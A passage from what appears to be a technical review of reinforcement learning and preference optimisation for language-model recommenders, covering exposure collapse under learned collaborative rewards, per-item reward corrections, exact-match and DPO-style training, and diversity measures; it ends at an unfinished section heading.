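S-DPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong items, uses no outside scorer. Its implicit reward is how far the model has raised the right item's probability relative to the wrong ones, compared with a reference model. This margin also diverged from accuracy on the industrial data, but the two stayed closer together on the toys data.

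The comparison was unusually hard on the model-based rewards. The best reward's scores match those from Tan and colleagues' runs that skipped supervised training, so a plain language model apparently had to learn the whole task from each reward.

Kong and colleagues had a similar experience with MiniOneRec. Li and colleagues report that Kong's team replaced the rank-aware penalty with SASRec's scores, saw accuracy fall and suspected reward hacking. Neither team identified which part of the score caused the problem.

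### A collapse that the hit rate barely registers

Li and colleagues tried to find that part. They used two Amazon datasets: Beauty, with 7,819 products and 15,750 test users, and Sports and Outdoors, with 10,052 products and 19,679 test users. They tested each dataset with semantic IDs and with atomic IDs, which give each product its own single token, for a total of four settings.

The starting point in each setting was a supervised model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. GRPO then trained it for 400 steps, using SASRec's raw score as the reward. Each step covered 64 prompts, with a group of sixteen outputs per prompt. Between 16% and 20% of the groups came from prompts without a purchase history, such as requests for the ID belonging to a given title. SASRec can't score those outputs, so they kept the exact-match reward. The results below are averages of three runs, with the starting model's figure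 before each arrow.

| Setting | Distinct first-ranked items | HR@10, all users | HR@10, users with a mid-popularity held-out item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, semantic IDs | 1,317 → 837 | 0.0851 → 0.0843 | 0.0346 → 0.0315 |
| Sports, semantic IDs | 840 → 169 | 0.0473 → 0.0418 | 0.0123 → 0.0054 |
| Beauty, atomic IDs | 857 → 544 | 0.0899 → 0.0888 | 0.0396 → 0.0284 |
| Sports, atomic IDs | 463 → 168 | 0.0487 → 0.0496 | 0.0097 → 0.0051 |

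The number of distinct first-ranked items fell by 36% to 80% across the four settings, so exposure collapsed in all of them. HR@10 fell clearly in only one, Sports with semantic IDs. On Beauty with semantic IDs, the change in HR@10 was too small to distinguish from chance in any of the three runs, although NDCG@10 fell from 0.0491 to 0.0473. A team tracking only HR@10 in that setting would have missed both the small loss of accuracy and the exposure collapse.

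The last column covers users whose held-out item lies between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity. Their hit rate fell by between 9% and 56%. On Sports with atomic IDs, it nearly halved even though the overall hit rate rose. These 7,563 users lost about 35 hits, while everyone else gained about 53. The overall rate rose because the model got better at serving users who wanted popular products.

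### Ruling out other causes

To check whether reinforcement learning narrows recommendations whatever the reward, Li and colleagues gave each valid output a random reward and kept everything else the same. The count of distinct first-ranked items stayed within 21 of the starting model's in every setting, and HR@10 hardly changed. But in a further test with atomic IDs and about three times the learning rate (the size of each update), random rewards cut the Sports count from 463 to 356. The collaborative reward cut it to 133 at the same learning rate.

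SASRec does not itself recommend the same few products to everyone, so the language model did not learn to do this by copying it. When SASRec ranked the catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports, more than the starting models did. Its rankings also contained information about individual users. Its HR@10 was 0.0695 on Beauty and 0.0381 on Sports, compared with 0.0130 and 0.0193 when the researchers gave every user the same list, ordered by each product's average score.

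An exact-match reward with the rank-aware penalty didn't cause a collapse either. On Beauty, the count rose from 1,317 to 1,659 with semantic IDs and from 857 to 953 with atomic IDs. On Sports, it fell from 840 to 788 with semantic IDs and from 463 to 406 with atomic IDs. HR@10 ended above the starting model's in all four settings. The learning rates were equal with atomic IDs, but the comparison with semantic IDs is slightly uneven because the exact-match runs used a rate about three times as high. A higher rate would normally move a model further from its starting point, so it doesn't explain why these runs kept their variety, although it may have contributed to the gain on Beauty.

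### How a personal score can produce an impersonal model

Although the scorer gave its highest scores to a varied set of items, the model trained on those scores ranked only a few items at the top. A small example suggests how this can happen. The scorer rates a catalogue of one blockbuster, B, and two specialist items, X and Y, for two users.

| Item | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 | Mean | User 1, minus mean | User 2, minus mean |
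|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Y | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

The scorer ranks X first for user 1 and Y first for user 2, so a model that tells the users apart can earn at most 4.2 per recommendation. A model that ignores the user earns 2.6 by always recommending X or always recommending Y. If it always recommends B, it earns 4.0, only 0.2 below that maximum.

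GRPO doesn't correct for this, because it subtracts the average reward over different items for one user, and B is above that average for both users. If each user's group contains all three items, B has an advantage of +0.64 for both users. X has +0.77 for user 1 and −1.41 for user 2, an average of −0.32, and Y has the same values with the users swapped. The same weights serve both users, so until the model can distinguish between the users, the updates for X and Y largely work against each other, while every update for B raises its probability.

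In the right-hand columns, the reward is instead the score minus the item's average score over all users. A model that ignores the user now receives an average reward of zero, whatever it recommends, and one that distinguishes between users receives 1.6.

Even with the original scores, the highest reward goes to the model that recommends X to one user and Y to the other. A sufficiently capable model, trained for long enough, should learn to do this. On this account, the collapse happens before that point because the impersonal part of the reward is easier to learn. However, more optimisation didn't restore variety in the range that Li and colleagues tested. When they raised the learning rate on Beauty with atomic IDs from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ and then to 10⁻⁵, the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 776 to 544 to 482. At the lowest rate, the drop from the starting model was 9%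 on Beauty and 27% on Sports, so neither would have counted as exposure collapse.

### Training on each part of the score

To test the idea, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

r(u, i) is SASRec's score for user u and item i. The item mean m(i) is the item's average score over many users' histories, and the residual ε(u, i) is r(u, i) minus m(i). The researchers estimated the means from 4,000 training histories, scoring the whole catalogue for each. Using 500 histories instead barely changed the outcome. They then trained separate models on the item means and the residuals.

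With semantic IDs, training on the item mean alone cut the number of distinct first-ranked items on Beauty from 1,317 in the starting model to 32, and HR@10 fell from 0.0851 to 0.0318. On Sports, it left only 15 distinct first-ranked items. With atomic IDs, the same training left 346 on Beauty and 130 on Sports. Training on the residual alone with semantic IDs increased the number on Beauty to 1,830.

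Variety also increased with every reduction in the item mean's weight in all four settings. On Beauty with semantic IDs, there were 358 distinct first-ranked items at double the normal weight, 837 at the normal weight, 1,349 at half the normal weight and 1,830 with the item mean removed. This is strong evidence that the item mean contributes to the collapse, because the researchers changed nothing else.

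They didn't establish how much of the original collapse it caused. The two parts may interact when a model trains on both, and the residual can also narrow recommendations. On Sports with atomic IDs, training on the residual alone left 266 distinct first-ranked items, 43% fewer than the starting model's 463. That still meets the study's definition of exposure collapse.

A few items caused much of the harm. Correcting only the 1% of products with the highest means (79 products on Beauty) recovered 27% to 44% of the difference between the raw score and the fully corrected one, and correcting the top half recovered 91% to 99%. Timing also mattered, and early narrowing seems hard to undo. On Beauty with semantic IDs, phasing the correction in over the 400 steps left 1,223 distinct first-ranked items, compared with 1,349 for a constant half-strength correction, which removes about as much in total.

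The item mean is related to popularity but not identical to it. How often people had bought or reviewed a product (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 38% of the variation in item means on Beauty and 67% on Sports. SASRec also gives some products high average scores for other reasons.

### Attempted repairs and their costs

Li and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the collapse. The table gives the results with semantic IDs, where the differences were largest.

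| Training | Beauty: HR@10 | Beauty: distinct first-ranked items | Sports: HR@10 | Sports: distinct first-ranked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| Collaborative reward, uncorrected | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Tenfold KL penalty | 0.0843 | 847 | 0.0426 | 192 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0845 | 956 | 0.0416 | 155 |
| Per-user standardisation | 0.0821 | 699 | 0.0414 | 205 |
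| Popularity penalty | 0.0852 | 1,377 | 0.0447 | 349 |
| Per-item centring | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
| Per-item standardisation | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |
| Exact match plus rank-aware penalty | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 0.0495 | 788 |

Raising the KL penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.01 changed the count by no more than 23 in any setting. Both weights were too small to keep a fully trained model near its starting point. GRPO rescales rewards so that typical differences within a group are around 1, and by the formula for the penalised optimum, a difference of 1 at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of one item over another by e¹⁰⁰. The experiment shows that a tenfold increase in a tiny penalty does not help, but it did not test a strong one.

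Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It helped a little on Beauty but made results slightly worse on Sports. Two cruder changes, using the raw reward without averaging and cutting the group size to two, also failed to prevent the narrowing, and both reduced accuracy. So the narrowing isn't caused by GRPO's specific calculations.

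Per-user standardisation, borrowed from the HiLaR system, rescales each user's scores over the whole catalogue and clips extreme values. It subtracts the same number from all of a user's scores, so in the small example B would still have a higher average than the other two items. Compared with the uncorrected reward, the results were no better on Beauty and only marginally better on Sports.

The popularity penalty subtracts up to three points from an item's score, depending on how popular the item is. On Beauty, it gave slightly more variety than the starting model with the same accuracy. On Sports, it recovered only part of the loss.

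Per-item centring subtracts the item's mean from its score, which is the same as training on the residual. It increased variety in all four settings compared with the uncorrected reward. It also improved HR@10 in three of them, but on Beauty with semantic IDs it lowered HR@10 to 0.0813, a loss of about 4% from the starting model that was statistically significant in every run. Centring might lower HR@10 because it discards the item's mean score, which contains some real information about quality. In the small example, B earns no reward for any user after centring, including a user who would have bought it.

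A half-strength correction avoided most of that loss on Beauty, leaving 1,349 distinct first-ranked items and an HR@10 of 0.0850, both about equal to the starting model's. On Sports it was more accurate than full centring, at 0.0456 against 0.0433, but left only 364 distinct first-ranked items. A designer would have to choose the strength separately for each catalogue.

After centring, per-item standardisation divides each residual by the spread of that item's scores across users. Centring alone favours items whose scores vary widely. If one item's residuals run from −3 to +3 and another's from −0.5 to +0.5, the first can receive a reward six times as large when it suits the user. The division puts both items on the same scale, and a minimum divisor prevents very large rewards for items with very little spread. On Sports with semantic IDs, standardisation raised the count from 699 under centring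 to 1,652 and also raised HR@10.

Standardisation also helped the users whom the collapse had hurt most. Among those whose held-out item was moderately popular, HR@10 rose to between 1.3 and 2.8 times its level under the uncorrected reward. It ended above the starting model's HR@10 with semantic IDs and slightly below it with atomic IDs. A lower HR@10 among users who wanted popular items offset part of this gain. On Beauty with semantic IDs, theirs was 0.1416, compared with 0.1556 under the uncorrected reward.

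With semantic IDs, the exact-match reward (last row of the table) gave a higher HR@10 than every repaired collaborative reward on both datasets, though it used a higher learning rate. With atomic IDs and equal learning rates, it still scored highest on Beauty, at 0.0925 to 0.0904, but fell below standardisation on Sports, at 0.0501 to 0.0513. The main reason to use a repaired collaborative reward is therefore variety, but on Beauty with semantic IDs the exact-match reward provided most of that variety too.

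### Other scorers and other models

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with three scorers other than SASRec: GRU4Rec, an older sequence model; a two-tower model, which compares a vector for the user with a vector for the item; and a model that predicts clicks. Including SASRec, they tested sixteen combinations of scorer, dataset and naming scheme. The uncorrected reward reduced variety in all sixteen, and both per-item corrections improved on it each time.

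Accuracy held up less consistently. Centring kept HR@10 within 0.004 of its value under the uncorrected reward throughout. Standardisation did badly in one case, with the two-tower scorer on Sports and semantic IDs, where HR@10 fell 17%, from 0.0475 to 0.0392, while the number of distinct first-ranked items rose from 412 to 3,079. Some of that extra variety probably came from worse recommendations.

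Two slightly larger language models also ranked a narrower range of items first after training on Beauty with semantic IDs. Llama-3.2-1B lost 41% of its distinct first-ranked items and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 23%, which falls short of the threshold for exposure collapse. HR@10 rose for both. The study tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models would narrow too. They might learn to tell users apart sooner, which would weaken the tendency to favour items that score well for everyone if the explanation above is right.

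All these results also come from offline tests on two categories of one shop, so they don't show whether shoppers would have preferred the 1,915 different first choices to the 837. Li and colleagues caution that broader exposure alone doesn't make a system fair.

### Keeping only the scorer's favourites

A team can discard most of a scorer's numbers instead of correcting them. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) took rewards from a frozen teacher, the Deep Interest Network, which is a conventional ranking model trained on the same purchases. The generative model proposed 32 items for each user. The five items that the teacher scored highest received a reward of 1, and the other 27 received 0. In a second version, each item's reward was the teacher's score, between 0 and 1.

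The generative model was a version of the semantic-ID recommender that Rajput and colleagues introduced. The table gives HR@10 on three Amazon datasets.

| Training | Beauty | Toys | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.0682 | 0.0583 | 0.0391 |
| GRPO, binary rewards | 0.0734 | 0.0608 | 0.0417 |
| GRPO, continuous rewards | 0.0647 | 0.0521 | 0.0379 |
| GBPO, binary rewards | 0.0775 | 0.0771 | 0.0478 |
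| GBPO, continuous rewards | 0.0687 | 0.0698 | 0.0459 |

Gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO) is the paper's training method. Under GRPO, the update from a poorly scored sample can grow without limit as the sample becomes more probable relative to an older copy of the model. GBPO caps that update and shrinks it towards zero once the sample is improbable.

Binary rewards produced better results than continuous ones on all three datasets under both methods. With GRPO, continuous rewards left the model less accurate than before training. The comparison is a little rough because the binary figures are averages of three runs and the continuous ones come from single runs. Still, the consistent pattern suggests that the fine differences between the teacher's scores were mostly noise for predicting the next purchase.

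Making the reward coarser helped only up to a point. In separate GBPO runs on toys, rewarding only the teacher's top-ranked item gave an HR@10 of 0.0661, rewarding its top five gave 0.0792, and rewarding its top sixteen gave 0.0682.

The continuous scores didn't cause the unstable training that motivated the paper, because GRPO and four related methods all broke down with both kinds of reward. In each case, validation HR@10 fell more than 0.02 below its best value, which never happened with GBPO. (The GRPO rows in the table come from the best checkpoint before the breakdown.) Zheng and colleagues call the breakdown "collapse", but it is a loss of accuracy and has nothing to do with exposure.

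The most surprising result is that GBPO performed well when a model similar to SASRec picked the top five, with an HR@10 of 0.0796 on Beauty, 0.0869 on Toys and 0.0485 on Sports. Such a scorer can evidently be a useful guide, even though Tan and colleagues had found that training on SASRec's scores roughly halved accuracy compared with exact match. The difference can't be attributed to binary labels alone, because Zheng and colleagues also started from a supervised model, kept some supervised training going throughout and selected the best checkpoint on validation data. Each of these limits how far a model can drift while optimising for the scorer's rewards.

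Reinforcement learning added little over simpler ways of using the teacher model, a Deep Interest Network. In a single-run comparison, training the model to reproduce the teacher's preferences directly gave an HR@10 of 0.0766 on Beauty, against 0.0774 for GBPO, the reinforcement learning method. Each method led on six of the twelve accuracy measures.

Zheng and colleagues didn't measure diversity, which binary labels could reduce. If the scorer in the small example rewarded its top two items for each user, B would earn 1 from both users, as much as X earns from user 1 and Y from user 2. A model could then get the full reward by recommending B to everyone, and telling the users apart would earn it nothing more. Binary labels may therefore fix the noise in a teacher's scores but also encourage a model to recommend the same items to everyone.

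### Learning to score a whole basket

A learned reward can also do better than exact match. In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a language model receives a shopping request, searches a large catalogue with several tools, and returns three to seven products with a reason for each. Someone who wants to take up the guitar, for example, needs a guitar, a tuner, picks and a strap rather than four guitars. The reference answer is a set of products that one customer bought or rated highly within a week. Another language model checked that the products belonged together and wrote a request to fit them.

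The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on two rewards. The exact-recovery reward was the share of reference products that the model found. The learned reward came from a separate network, which they trained to score real pairs of request and basket above pairs with changed products or the wrong request. Both rewards were −1 for an invalid report, such as one with too few products.

| Training | H&M clothing: products recovered | H&M: valid reports | Musical instruments: products recovered | Instruments: valid reports |
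|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11% | 100% | 6.07% | 100% |
| Exact-recovery reward | 1.30% | 99.95% | 10.40% | 99.85% |
| Learned reward | 1.95% | 95.15% | 9.00% | 100% |

Each trained model in the table was trained and tested on the same kind of products. The learned reward did better than the exact-recovery reward on clothing and worse on musical instruments. Aouali and colleagues suggest that graded feedback helps most when exact hits are rare, and a rough calculation supports this. GRPO compared a group of four reports for each request. If each report has five products and hits are independent, the untrained model would find at least one reference product in about 20% of groups on clothing and 71% on instruments. The exact-recovery reward would therefore give no training signal for most clothing requests.

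The clothing result needs some caution because the gain of 0.65 percentage points is equivalent to only about 13 fully recovered baskets among 1,960 test requests, and it comes from a single training run for each reward. The model with the learned reward also returned invalid reports almost 5% of the time, despite the penalty. The gain already accounts for these reports, which score zero, but customers would have received nothing usable in those cases.

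Unlike the data for the collaborative rewards, the training data for this reward included the same basket with both the right request and a wrong one. A network that used only the products would give both pairs the same score, so to tell them apart, the network has to learn how the products relate to the request. This should discourage a large item mean like the one Li and colleagues found in SASRec's scores, although Aouali and colleagues didn't count how many different products their models recommended.

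Each model was also tested on the other shop's requests. On clothing, the model trained on musical instruments with the exact-recovery reward recovered 1.95% of the products, the same as the model trained on clothing with the learned reward. So the exact-recovery reward matched the learned one on clothing when the model was trained on a catalogue where hits were common enough to learn from.

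## Experiments with rewards for finding the right item

An exact-match reward is given only for recommending the logged item, so a recommender can't raise it by exploiting another model's mistakes. The reward could still narrow the output, because a model that maximises hits puts all its probability on one item for each history. Researchers have seen this narrowing during training, but it doesn't always reduce the range of items shown across all users.

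### Sixteen samples, few products

Tan and colleagues trained recommenders on the exact-match reward, using three ways of collecting the sixteen outputs in each group. Ordinary sampling draws every output independently from the model's probabilities. Dynamic sampling draws 24 outputs, keeps the logged item if it is among them, then favours products that aren't yet in the group. Beam search returns sixteen different products.

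| Sampling | HR@10, industrial | HR@10, toys | Rollout diversity during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.1705 | 0.1086 | Always 1 |
| Dynamic | 0.1540 | 0.0901 | Fell sharply |
| Ordinary | 0.1447 | 0.0820 | Fell sharply |

Repeats are common because the recommender must name one of a few thousand products, whereas a chatbot has so many possible paragraphs that it seldom writes the same one twice. Constrained decoding blocks any text that doesn't lead to a product title, and after the first few tokens of a title, often only one product fits. A few products therefore get most of the probability, and training concentrates it further.

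Suppose a model gives twenty products a 5% chance each. Sixteen independent draws would contain about eleven different products, a rollout diversity of 0.70. If training then raised one product to 60% and another to 20%, with the other eighteen sharing the rest, sixteen draws would contain about five different products, and rollout diversity would fall to 0.31. Training would then keep comparing the right answer with the same few wrong ones. Larger groups contain more alternatives, and accuracy rose as Tan and colleagues increased the group size from 4 to 32.

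Beam search has other advantages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of repeats. It favours highly probable wrong items, which Shi and colleagues' work on partial AUC suggests is useful in itself. It also counts each product once in the update, regardless of its probability.

Ding, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation*, keeping random sampling but drawing a few extra outputs and discarding repeats. On Amazon purchases of games, HR@10 rose from 0.0820 to 0.0854, or 17 more hits among 5,000 test users, while HR@20 fell from 0.1154 to 0.1138. Removing repeats seems to help, but the gain is much smaller than that from beam search in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

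### Groups without a hit

GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that doesn't include the logged item. Ding and colleagues report that early in training, 80–90% of samples contained no hit. "Samples" probably means training prompts, each with its whole group of outputs, because the supervised model's top twenty contained the held-out item for only 9.8% of test users.

Narrow sampling makes the problem worse. If the right product has a 1% chance of being drawn, sixteen independent draws miss it 85% of the time. The model then learns mainly from users whose next purchase it already gave a high probability.

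The log names the right product even when the model fails to find it, and Ding and colleagues used this to learn from failed groups. They paired the logged item with each wrong output and applied SimPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another:

loss = −log σ(β × (s(right) − s(wrong)) − γ)

Here s is the average log-probability per token, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ sets how large a gap the training aims for. Adding this loss raised NDCG@10 from 0.0582 to 0.0598 but HR@10 only from 0.0896 to 0.0902, which is three more hits. The loss mostly gave higher ranks to products that the model was already finding.

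Plain GRPO produced most of the improvement, raising HR@10 from 0.0714 to 0.0822. But it was unstable even after careful tuning. Within 400 steps its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, had collapsed, and HR@1 fluctuated. The full method kept entropy steady with two further changes. It penalised large updates to tokens that were both unusually probable and unusually well rewarded, and it gave less weight to tokens that the catalogue makes inevitable, such as the rest of a title once its opening words match only one product.

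The full method made the recommender much better at finding unpopular items, even though it was rewarded for hits and the reward had no diversity bonus. For the least popular 80% of items, HR@10 was 126.1% higher than under supervised training. That increase was probably from a low base, and the comparison doesn't include plain GRPO, so it's unclear whether the stabilising changes caused the gain.

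### Narrow for each user, varied across users

In Li, Dong and colleagues' exact-match control, catalogue diversity rose on Beauty and fell slightly on Sports. This is compatible with a sharp fall in rollout diversity, because rollout diversity is measured across the samples for one user, while the control counted first choices across all users. In the following example, training lowers one measure and raises the other.

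| User | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | A 90%, B 5%, C 5% |
| 2 | A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | A 5%, B 90%, C 5% |
| 3 | A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | A 5%, B 5%, C 90% |

With four independent samples per user, rollout diversity falls from about 0.60 to 0.34, but the number of distinct first-ranked items rises from one to three because each user now has a different first-ranked item. If training had instead given A a 90% probability for all three users, rollout diversity would have fallen by the same amount, but the number of distinct first-ranked items would have stayed at one.

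Tan and colleagues didn't count first-ranked items across users, and Li, Dong and colleagues trained with beam search, which keeps rollout diversity at 1. So neither study shows how recommendations across the catalogue change when ordinary sampling becomes less diverse.

Narrower samples may simply mean that the model predicts the user's next purchase more accurately. A model that always predicted it correctly would produce the same item in all sixteen samples, giving the lowest possible rollout diversity, 1/16. Ding and colleagues' plain GRPO run partly fits this explanation, since it ended with lower entropy and a higher hit rate than the supervised model.

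But a model can become more certain without learning more. If 40% of users with a certain history buy a tent next, a model trained for hits can put nearly all its probability on the tent and still be wrong 60% of the time. On the games data, even Ding and colleagues' best model had the held-out item in its top five for only 6.8% of test users, so a model that was nearly certain of its first choice would be badly overconfident. Overconfidence doesn't directly harm a ranked list, because only the order matters, but it makes the samples used in training less varied. Distinct samples can therefore help even if the model first narrowed its choices because of something it had really learned.

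### A reward made of the model's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids sampling during training. It learns from pairs that consist of the logged item and an item the user didn't choose, which designers often pick at random. No program hands out a reward. Instead, DPO works backwards from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(i) = π_ref(i) × exp(r(i)/β) / Z, to find the reward that would make the current model optimal:

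r(i) = β log(π(i) / π_ref(i)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every item a given user might see, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. This leaves the margin:

margin = β log(π(right) / π_ref(right)) − β log(π(wrong) / π_ref(wrong))

Training minimises −log σ(margin), so it always pushes the margin up. However, the margin measures changes in probability relative to the reference model, while accuracy depends on the order of all the items, so the margin can rise without accuracy improving. In one example, a user's next purchase was a tent, the training pair is the tent and a lamp, and β is 0.1.

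| Item | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stove | 12% | 20% |
| Tent (logged) | 10% | 5% |
| Sleeping bag | 8% | 8% |
| Lamp (wrong item in the pair) | 1% | 0.01% |

The margin rises from 0 to 0.1 × (log 0.5 − log 0.01) = 0.39, although the tent has become half as probable and dropped from second place to third. Nearly all of the apparent progress comes from lowering the probability of a lamp that would not have ranked near the top anyway.

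This margin diverged from accuracy in Tan and colleagues' industrial runs of S-DPO, a version of DPO that compares each right item with several wrong ones (three in this case). The two agreed more closely on toys, but this is weak evidence because NDCG@10 changed very little there.

S-DPO's margin grew, but its final accuracy was about the same as that of D³, which relies on supervised training and a better decoding procedure. S-DPO's HR@10 was 0.1524 on industrial supplies and 0.0897 on toys, compared with 0.1500 and 0.0940 for D³. Preference training therefore added roughly nothing to accuracy, though a team watching only the margin would have thought it was working well.

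### Too many easy comparisons

In *Dynamic Position Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DMPO, a variant of DPO that compares the right item with the average of several wrong ones. Wrong items are easy to add, because a shop has thousands of products that any given user ignored. They found that beyond a certain number of wrong items, accuracy dropped while the training loss kept falling.

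They blame the easy cases, because the supervised starting model already gives most random items a low probability, which leaves only a few wrong items competing with the right one. During training, the share of wrong items that the model rated at least as probable as the right one rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, when it should have fallen.

The loss can hide this. Suppose there are fifteen wrong items, fourteen easy and one hard, and β = 1, as in the settings that Hu and colleagues used. If training makes each easy item a hundred times less probable, the margin rises by 14/15 × log 100 = 4.30. If the hard item also becomes twice as probable, the margin falls by only log 2 / 15 = 0.05. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.01, which looks like near-perfect learning, even though the comparison with the hard item, the only one that mattered, has got worse.

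The remedy, DynamicPO, trains only on the hard cases. If the model rates any wrong items above the right one, DynamicPO uses those. Otherwise it sorts the wrong items into three clusters by log-probability and uses the most probable cluster. It keeps 3.4 wrong items on average. It also adjusts β for each one, so the model can move further from the reference model on the hardest comparisons.

The table gives HR@1 when Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, had to pick the right item from 21 candidates.

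| Training | LastFM (music) | Goodreads (books) | Steam (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.5848 | 0.5349 | 0.6383 |
| DMPO with DynamicPO | 0.6661 | 0.6728 | 0.6990 |
| S-DPO | 0.6617 | 0.6778 | 0.6948 |
| S-DPO with DynamicPO | 0.6666 | 0.6843 | 0.6998 |

The LastFM test set contains 122 listening histories, so the gain over DMPO is about ten more correct answers. The Goodreads gain is more reliable, at about 80 more correct answers out of 600. A much simpler rule, keeping the three most probable wrong items, achieved 79% of the gain on LastFM and 94% on Goodreads. The main benefit therefore comes from dropping easy comparisons rather than from the clustering.

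DynamicPO barely improved S-DPO. This supports the diagnosis, because S-DPO's loss already gives more weight to wrong items that the model scores highly, whereas DMPO's average weights all wrong items equally. However, the test used twenty random alternatives, which are much easier to beat than a whole catalogue, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure diversity.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes the same symptom, in which models kept improving on their training objective while their recommendations stopped improving or got worse. The paper traces this to a common pattern in how models learn from preference data. It proposes a method called SIRIUS, which adds learning signals that help the model separate relevant items from irrelevant ones, so that training doesn't depend on a small set of comparisons.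 SIRIUS improved recommendation quality on several benchmarks.

The two remedies may be compatible, even though DynamicPO discards comparisons and SIRIUS adds information beyond what a few comparisons provide. Three random wrong items will usually miss the real competitors, and fifteen may include one but dilute its effect.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that DPO can amplify accidental correlations in logged choices, which arise from the conditions under which people made them. For instance, a model trained on December purchases might learn that people who buy books also want wrapping paper. Choosing better wrong items can't correct such misleading data. The paper's variant of DPO is designed to keep recommendations accurate when conditions change, and it did better in tests with four kinds of shift.

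### Preference training and popular items

Earlier work had linked DPO to repetitive recommendations. *SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to recommend from 100 items, divided into five groups by popularity, without seeing any user history. After supervised training, the model slightly favoured the most popular group, but after DPO with randomly chosen wrong items, almost all its recommendations came from that group.

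They also derived the policy at which DPO would settle:

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) × (p(i) / q(i))^(1/β)

Here p(i) is how often item i is the logged choice for a given history, and q(i) is how often training uses it as the wrong item. Choosing the wrong item at random makes q(i) the same for every item, so only p(i) matters. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If one item is the logged choice 11% of the time and another 10%, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If one item is twice as likely as the other, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

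Because p(i) depends on the user's history, the formula favours whatever that user is most likely to choose, which may differ from person to person and isn't necessarily a bestseller. In the test without histories, the model had no information to distinguish users, so p(i) was just overall popularity.

Results with real histories fit this milder reading. The table shows the number of distinct items recommended per 100 test users, when each user receives one recommendation. The figures in brackets show the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items.

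| Dataset | Supervised model | S-DPO | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 19 (26%) | 18 (24%) | 28 (15%) |
| Goodreads (books) | 14 (32%) | 16 (33%) | 21 (22%) |
| Amazon CDs | 32 (26%) | 32 (21%) | 39 (17%) |
| Steam (games) | 19 (39%) | 21 (35%) | 29 (26%) |

S-DPO barely changed the number of distinct items recommended and reduced the top three items' share of recommendations on CDs and Steam. DMPO gave similar results. Most of the repetition was already present in the supervised model, where three games made up 39% of the Steam recommendations.

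SPRec alternates short rounds of supervised training and DPO, and uses the model's own recommendations as the wrong items, so q(i) in the formula becomes the model's own probability for item i. An item that the model recommends more often than users choose it has a ratio below 1 and becomes less probable. Once the model's probabilities match the log, every ratio is 1 and the DPO step gives no incentive to sharpen them further.

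SPRec increased variety on all four datasets, and much of the increase came from its choice of wrong items. On Goodreads, the same training loop with random wrong items produced only 14 distinct recommendations per 100 users, but it was more accurate, with an HR@5 of 0.0420 compared with 0.0330 for SPRec. On MovieLens, SPRec was both more varied and more accurate than the random version, so extra variety doesn't always reduce accuracy.

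### Does mathematics offer a warning?

Language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning also become less varied. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, sampled eight solutions per problem and measured what share of the equations in them were unique. Among correct solutions, GRPO lowered this share from 0.50 to 0.41 for a model with half a billion parameters, averaged over six benchmarks. The rate of solving problems at the first attempt rose from 20.9% to 24.8%. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because it covers only problems that each model solved at least twice, and these differ between models.)

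They attribute the loss to chance. In a simulation, two kinds of correct answer earned the same reward, but random sampling favoured one early on, which made it more likely to be sampled again. In 832 of 900 runs, one kind became so rare that a group would contain less than one example on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

The result may not carry over to ranking, because a mathematics problem can have many correct solutions that earn the same reward. Under a KL penalty, the best policy would keep these solutions in their original proportions, so losing some of them is a side effect of training. An exact-match reward gives credit for only one item per user, and items that similar users choose more often earn more on average. Dropping the less likely items therefore increases a recommender's average reward.

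Recommenders are also better protected against missing the right product by chance. Beam search doesn't depend on random draws, so a highly probable product usually enters the group, although the search can drop it early if the first part of its name has a low probability. If the logged product is missing from the group, training can still use it, as Ding and colleagues did. The mathematics result is closer to a fall in rollout diversity than to exposure collapse, since it concerns different answers to the same problem.

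## Experiments on invalid items and degraded text

Many recommenders can only output real catalogue items, so their validity rate can't fall. When a model can write any sequence of codes or words, reinforcement learning can make it name items that don't exist. Text written for another model to read can also become longer and less accurate while the reward rises.

### IDs that match no item

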